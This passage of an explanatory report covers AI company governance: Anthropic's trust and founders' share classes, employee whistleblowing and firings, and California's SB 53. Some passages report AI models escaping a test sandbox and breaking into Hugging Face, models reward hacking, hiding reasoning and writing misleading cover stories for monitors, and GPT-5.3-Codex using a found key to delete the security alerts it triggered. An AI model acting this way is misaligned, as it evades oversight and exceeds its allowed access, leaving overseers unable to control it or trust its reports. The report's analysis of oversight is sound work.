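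The vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority. If they had split three to three with the other directors, Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie, provided he had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, his side would have won such a dispute. Whether the trust has since filled the seat is unconfirmed.

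Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's founders helped choose the original group. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

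Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trust's areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees has made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This need not be a fault, since a former central banker knows a great deal about keeping an unpopular commitment while others demand faster growth. But the trustees would probably need independent technical advice to challenge Anthropic's view that a model is safe.

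So far the trust has mainly chosen directors and trustees. It also advises Anthropic's leaders and has a role in the company's Risk Reports. It is not known to have removed a director, stopped a release or publicly opposed the company, even when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

The trust's power over a particular release is also unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic must notify it before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust's surest way to stop such a release is to elect directors who will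 intervene, and those directors have to find out about the danger in time. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Its lawyers have defended this as a failsafe against trustees misusing their position. This is reasonable, because trustees who elect their own successors could otherwise make serious mistakes that nobody could correct. But outsiders could not see how strong the protection was. As of early October 2026, loops found that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which may limit the trust's choice of directors, was public. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic published them during its share offering.

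### The founders' share

Anthropic filed a confidential draft for its public offering on June 1, 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give its founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked shareholders to approve a plan giving the seven cofounders collective control over most corporate matters.

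Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, set out the plan in five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the cofounders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven cofounders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't elect | No |
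| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders vote their single share as a group. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if 60% of public votes favor a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes also count in favor, and it passes. Public shareholders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are divided. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

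After that, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Outsiders would need several years to replace the whole board, even if they won every vote. The trust's share does not expire.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Before the offering, investors with preferred shares elected the director in Razavi's seat, which was one of the few formal powers outside investors had. The founders' share now controls all three seats that the trust doesn't fill. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so its committee for nominating directors doesn't have to be fully independent. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

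The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so they would gain less from a rising share price than most founders do. But each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the 20% they would keep would be worth more than $4 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. A pause that lowered the share price would therefore still cost each founder a lot of money.

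Extra votes for founders protect Anthropic's purpose only if the founders remain committed to it. Those votes prevent a majority of public shareholders from forcing the founders to speed up or slow down, so the trust is the main body that could restrain the founders.

### Who would win a dispute

Suppose the trust's directors decide that a model is too dangerous to release, and Amodei disagrees. If all four of their seats are filled and they vote together, they can outvote the other three directors. A board majority can normally also replace a chief executive. Anthropic's shareholders can't reverse these decisions by voting out the four directors, because only the trust can remove them.

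Anthropic's founders might still have a legal way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them do so if employees join them. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, so they had to threaten their company's future to bring back Altman. At Anthropic, an equally angry staff could apparently join the founders in a formal vote. This would avoid a chaotic revolt, but it would also make the trust weakest in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's board lost.

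No dispute like that has become public at Anthropic. This may be because the company drops plans when its directors object, or because the trust simply agrees with management. Outsiders face the same uncertainty about OpenAI's safety committee, although Kolter's testimony at least describes occasions when the committee caused a delay.

Anthropic's defenders can rightly say that its investors have less power to threaten it with a loss of funds than OpenAI's had in 2023, because Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a related private sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). But Mowshowitz estimates that it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It will need enormous revenue to pay for this, and a long pause would reduce that revenue. Google and the chip company Broadcom also bought shares in November, so some of the businesses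 Anthropic depends on now have a direct interest in its share price.

OpenAI's Foundation will face similar pressure if the company goes public, which its finance chief has told staff will happen in 2027 or sooner. A stock market listing would not by itself remove the Foundation's power to appoint directors, and the Foundation would have to approve most new shares that carry a vote on directors. But the company has other obligations that make stopping expensive, including an agreement in its 2025 deal with Microsoft to buy another $250 billion of cloud services (Fortune, 2025). The Foundation's directors are not allowed to weigh shareholders' interests when they consider a dangerous release, but they will still know about these obligations.

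Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of its trustees. OpenAI's arrangement is a similar gamble on its directors, who have clear legal powers but little independence from the company. Both structures make it harder for shareholders to demand speed and give a few people the right to refuse a launch. For a refusal to last, those people would also need reliable information, enough money to survive the delay and a staff willing to support them. Staff support is the hardest of these to predict. OpenAI's employees defended their chief executive in 2023, but many of Anthropic's joined because of its safety practices and might side with the trust if it defended one of them.

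## Employees who try to hold their companies to the rules

Employees can see a company break its own rules before directors, regulators or customers know. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble more than three weeks before the company disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the escape for weeks. The staff saw no need to stop the test. Employees can therefore fail to recognize a problem even when they are close to it, though in this case nobody outside the company had the chance to notice it at all.

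Employees also have some leverage over a company, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. A safety researcher who resigns in protest can discourage others from applying.

Several things weaken employees' power to hold their companies to the rules. One is that AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees of a private company can usually sell only when it arranges a sale. Someone who angers the company may therefore put years of pay at risk.

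Staff must also keep secrets. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote when he resigned that OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). He also thought people often dismissed warnings about AI from inside the industry as hype. Kokotajlo told Fortune that researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate.

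Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, describes his former colleagues' dilemma in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He writes that they can stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. Anthropic used nearly the same argument about being replaced when it withdrew its pledge to pause. An employee who accepts this argument will find it hard to resign over almost anything.

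### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could turn that stake into cash.

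Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticize his former employer, although he estimated that the equity he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would take that risk, and those who signed couldn't explain why they were silent.

Sam Altman responded within a day or so that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature. The signature made his explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove he had read every clause. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is also a weak defense, because the threat alone could keep people quiet.

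About a week after the first report, OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticize it, unless the promise was mutual. The former employees kept their equity.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

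They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. A company that released a dangerous model after a week of tests might be breaking no law at all. The signatories asked companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism;
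- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most open to dispute. A company can reasonably worry that an employee who loses an internal argument will decide that the internal route has failed and publish the company's secrets. The signatories tried to limit this risk by accepting that staff should report internally first once a trustworthy anonymous process exists. But if employees could never go public, a company could hear their complaints without acting on any of them.

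OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. By then it had dropped the exit clause, the letter's most concrete target.

### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter. "The world is in peril," he wrote, as quoted by 10News. He was referring to more than AI, and suggested it had become hard to ensure that an organization's values guided its actions. He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule. Later that month the company dropped its pledge to pause.

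There were also two disputes at OpenAI that week. A researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to "manipulating users", according to KFGO. OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Both women objected to a particular product, and their complaints were easier to check than Sharma's. But the complaints were about protecting users from a chatbot, while OpenAI's safety framework deals with catastrophes.

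Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got far more attention. On September 8 he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His X posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon denied that they were a marketing stunt, and he had given up equity to leave (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), which makes marketing an unlikely motive.

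*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply is stronger evidence than most resignation letters because he still worked there and had a lot to lose. Anthropic is not known to have punished him, which also speaks well of the company.

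Benton had announced his departure about two weeks earlier. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research around the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Benton is joining METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. He thinks the public should demand stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and independent checks on safety frameworks. He said the problem went beyond any one company, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck.

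Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and a House Democrat told Axios that Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The speaker of New York's City Council, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to testify at an October hearing on proposed AI safeguards and urged other whistleblowers to come forward (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*).

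The companies responded too. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He made the promise on September 12, four days after Coxon's posts. Outsiders can't tell how long either company had been considering the idea, but the resignation made that week a good time to announce it.

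### The October dismissals

Within three weeks of that promise, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation and on alignment evaluations. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

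The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

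In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking material for an article in The Information about techniques that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had hurt their own efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

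Balesni had been in contact with other companies about keeping AI models monitorable. He said he had discussed the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

In Wang's case, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and she said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

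OpenAI did not link the firings to METR, but Korbak says he was told METR was the reason. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI did not object to Korbak's contact with METR but thought he had shared something he shouldn't have. Outside investigators need candid information, and the people who provide it will sometimes have to judge what they may share when no rule exists yet. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the details of the firings, but without those details its remaining staff can't tell which conduct to avoid, and cautious employees may tell evaluators less.

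OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of a memo he had sent the board about poor security. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. In both disputes, the company cited confidentiality, and the people it fired said they had been doing safety work with outsiders.

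The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what evaluators could see. The work has continued, and OpenAI invited METR onto its premises in November. But outsiders cannot observe how freely OpenAI's employees speak to the evaluators.

### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

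The sources described two technical problems. In reinforcement learning, models that get better at earning rewards also get better at cheating, for example by bypassing a safeguard to get a higher score. The most advanced internal models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. OpenAI had reported something similar about Astra.

Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but an internal model can still escape, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and outsiders would know even less about the models kept inside.

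OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson directly addressed the concern of employees who told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

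Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think, and companies with thousands of employees will always have some who disagree with their leaders. But these sources knew about models that nobody outside the companies could examine. Their decision to go to a journalist is also telling, because both companies have official channels for this kind of concern.

### Channels for raising concerns

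Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers employees who suspect a violation to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds legal protection.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
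|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's channel | Staff | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a director if the report is about that officer |
| OpenAI's policy | Employees | Suspected violations of law or company policy, including the Preparedness Framework | Managers, the company's legal or personnel staff, or an anonymous hotline; government agencies |
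| SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's AI safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |

The two company channels work best when someone has clearly broken a rule. Anthropic's officer also helps decide whether the company's Risk Reports are good enough, so an employee who disagrees with that decision would be complaining to one of the people who made it. Since version 3.0 there have also been fewer rules to break, so a release that alarms staff may involve no breach they could report.

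SB 53 partly fills the gap that the Right to Warn signatories identified, because it protects warnings about a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. In general, the danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these reports, so a new version of OpenAI's exit agreement could not lawfully stop a covered employee from making one.

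The law also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. These deadlines make it harder for a company to leave a complaint unanswered, though it may still investigate and do nothing.

Many employees fall outside SB 53. An engineer who builds ChatGPT features and happens to find a dangerous test result may not be responsible for assessing such risks, and contractors aren't covered. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a superior, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that aren't illegal. Neither law generally covers someone who goes to the press or posts on X. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect Coxon's warnings or the conversations behind the Axios report.

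### Whether the law covered the three researchers

Korbak, Balesni and Wang all worked on assessing or managing serious risks, so they were probably covered employees under SB 53. But the conduct in dispute doesn't look like a protected report. METR is a nonprofit with no authority over OpenAI's staff, and the law doesn't list outside evaluators among those who may receive a report. The same is true of the other companies Balesni contacted. Accidentally opening an executive's email and admitting it also isn't a warning about a catastrophic risk.

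They would have a better case if one of them had warned a superior about such a risk and OpenAI had fired that person partly for the warning. Balesni's discussions with executives and directors about his monitoring work might qualify, but the letter describes no specific warning. He would first have to show that a protected warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A vague reference to mishandled information would not be enough in court. None of the three is known to have sued.

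On the public facts, the dismissals mostly fall outside the law's protections. This is a serious gap now that both companies are inviting evaluators in, because the employees best able to explain a model's faults have no clear protection when they speak to those evaluators. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of recipients to whom disclosures are protected. OpenAI could act sooner by putting in writing how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as the three asked in their letter.

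### When staff pressure has worked

OpenAI gave up its exit clause in about a week because the demand was specific, the documents were public and the company lost almost nothing by giving in. Letting evaluators into the building is riskier, since they may see trade secrets and report unwelcome findings, but it doesn't by itself delay a launch. OpenAI had promised to let them in and had done so by November, two months after Coxon's resignation.

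Staff have had less success when they wanted something expensive. Jan Leike's resignation did not get alignment researchers the computing power OpenAI had promised, and Sharma's did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause. In both cases the company could thank the departing employee and carry on, and it had one fewer internal critic.

The pauses of 2026 are the main possible exceptions. Fear of further departures may have contributed to OpenAI's slowdown in August, though the break-in was probably the main cause. The Axios report may have added to the pressure on Anthropic, which paused general releases six days later, but the company had probably been discussing a decision of that size for longer. Money from its stock market listing also made a delay easier to afford.

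Employees have more power when they act together and stay. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and the company can't easily dismiss them all. Employees face a smaller version of the two-lab problem, since each would rather let others take the risk of objecting. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff overcame this problem within a few days by threatening to leave together, but their goal was to bring back the chief executive.

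## California's law on published safety rules

Employees can warn that a company is ignoring its safety framework, but until 2026 no US law specifically required an AI company to have one or to follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they write the framework themselves and can change it.

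### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the act's text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

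Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. The company must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

### What the law requires

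| Duty of a large developer | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | The public |
| Summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
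| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or in the 24-hour case a suitable authority such as the police |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection against theft and the dangers of internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. For instance, a company must explain how it uses outside testers, but it could comply by stating that it seldom uses them.

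The release report must summarize the company's risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A model card with this information is enough. If the law had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the law's threshold, Google could not lawfully have released the model weeks before publishing its model card. The "experimental" label probably wouldn't have helped, because the law exempts only access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, which would be hard to claim for a free product open to everyone.

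Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Only the state attorney general can sue for a violation. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't say how to count violations when a breach continues for weeks. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every 20 minutes. A fine of this size is far below the value of an early launch, so it would rarely change a company's decision by itself. A public lawsuit would probably worry a company more, especially one that is about to sell shares.

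### Breaking a rule and dropping it

Suppose a company's framework requires eight weeks of outside testing, and the company wants to launch a model in three. If it launches anyway, it violates its own framework and the state can fine it. If it first cuts the requirement to two weeks, it can launch legally. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification, and the law sets no standard for it. On a literal reading, the public could learn of the shorter test after the model is on sale, a delay that Anthropic's RSP does not allow.

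SB 53 therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise but not for changing it first. Companies were still changing their promises after the law took effect. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a recent Future of Life Institute index that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

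The disclosure rule still has some value because outsiders often miss such changes, as Zhu found. Under SB 53, a large developer can no longer make a material change to its framework without disclosing it, and it may not make false statements about whether it follows the framework. But the company only has to publish a justification for the change, which can be much vaguer than a list of what it changed.

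California could narrow the gap with a waiting period. A company could not weaken a rule to suit a model it was about to release if the change took effect only after six months, or only for models the company had not yet begun to train. This would be a mild version of the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules. A waiting period would also slow the correction of bad rules, and companies and the state would argue over which changes weaken a rule.

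### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53 while it was still a bill. On December 19, 2025, the company became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic set out its plan in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the RSP separate as "our voluntary safety policy". It said the RSP would describe best practices even where they exceeded or differed from the law.

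In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their safety practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly withdrew its pledge to pause. The law had little to do with that openness, because the pledge was in the document that Anthropic had just set apart from its legal duties.

Anthropic said the compliance framework covered cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which GovAI noted had disappeared from the RSP in version 3.0. The two documents also define catastrophe differently. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves legal definitions to the compliance documents. Under SB 53, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people qualifies.

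If Anthropic breaks a promise in its compliance framework, the state can seek a fine, whereas breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP mainly risks its reputation. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell any company to include only promises it is certain to keep in its compliance framework, and to put more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

This arrangement gives companies less reason to delete their boldest promises. A company with a single, binding document might delete them to avoid being sued, and the public could then no longer hold it to them. But the promises that go furthest beyond the legal minimum remain voluntary, and they are also the ones most likely to delay a launch.

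The separation may be less complete than Anthropic intends. The act defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP fits that definition fairly well, so the attorney general could argue that both documents bind the company. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic may not falsely claim to have kept a promise in the RSP, even if it may lawfully break that promise. No court is known to have ruled on either point.

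### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under the law concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On February 5, 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research, before large-scale internal use of such a model. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

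OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, had already described the framework's wording as "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find the wording ambiguous.

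Even on OpenAI's reading, much depends on whether the model could work alone for long periods, and the system card has evidence for and against this. The security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning, and the model solved none of them. But OpenAI's own tests in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model found a key in a log, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and finished the task.

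OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. When it faced similar uncertainty about hacking, it had no definitive proof that the model was High but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, the safeguards would have been due even under its own interpretation, and it did not have them, at least not in full. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not have been adequate protection against the dangers of internal deployment.

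The Midas Project therefore had a serious case, though the outcome in court would have been uncertain. The act excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The act doesn't specify whether a court should read an unclear rule in the company's favor.

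OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding a clause about long-range autonomy to the framework in January and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It is not known to have acted on the complaint. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other losses of control, but it is unconfirmed whether the suit includes a claim under SB 53.

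### The break-in that OpenAI did not have to report

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53's incident rules. According to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. Most incidents a company must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED's explanation that it excludes safety tests like the one OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and had not told the models to leave the test environment. The state could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would still have had to show that the models used deception and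 that the risk of a catastrophe had risen.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but now wanted the law to require companies to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, writing that large firms could absorb the costs but young ones often could not. The $500 million test would spare most young companies, unless California lowered it. OpenAI's request also fits the two-lab example, since the company had already paid for these safeguards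 and would benefit if its rivals had to pay too.

### Models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum user pointed to a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic was therefore counting operations in roughly the way the law does, and most of its 2026 models appear to fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

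SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a company if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the law's compute threshold. The word "most" suggests that it has, although Anthropic hasn't said which. But the duties to publish a report at release, apply the framework and report incidents cover only frontier models. Anthropic could legally skip all three for a Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It publishes system cards voluntarily, but SB 53 was supposed to make this kind of disclosure a legal requirement.

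The problem will grow as training methods improve. Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year, and better algorithms cut that to a third by next year. A company could then build an equally dangerous model with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and most of the law would not apply to it.

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish made this argument on the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said recent progress had come largely from better algorithms, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

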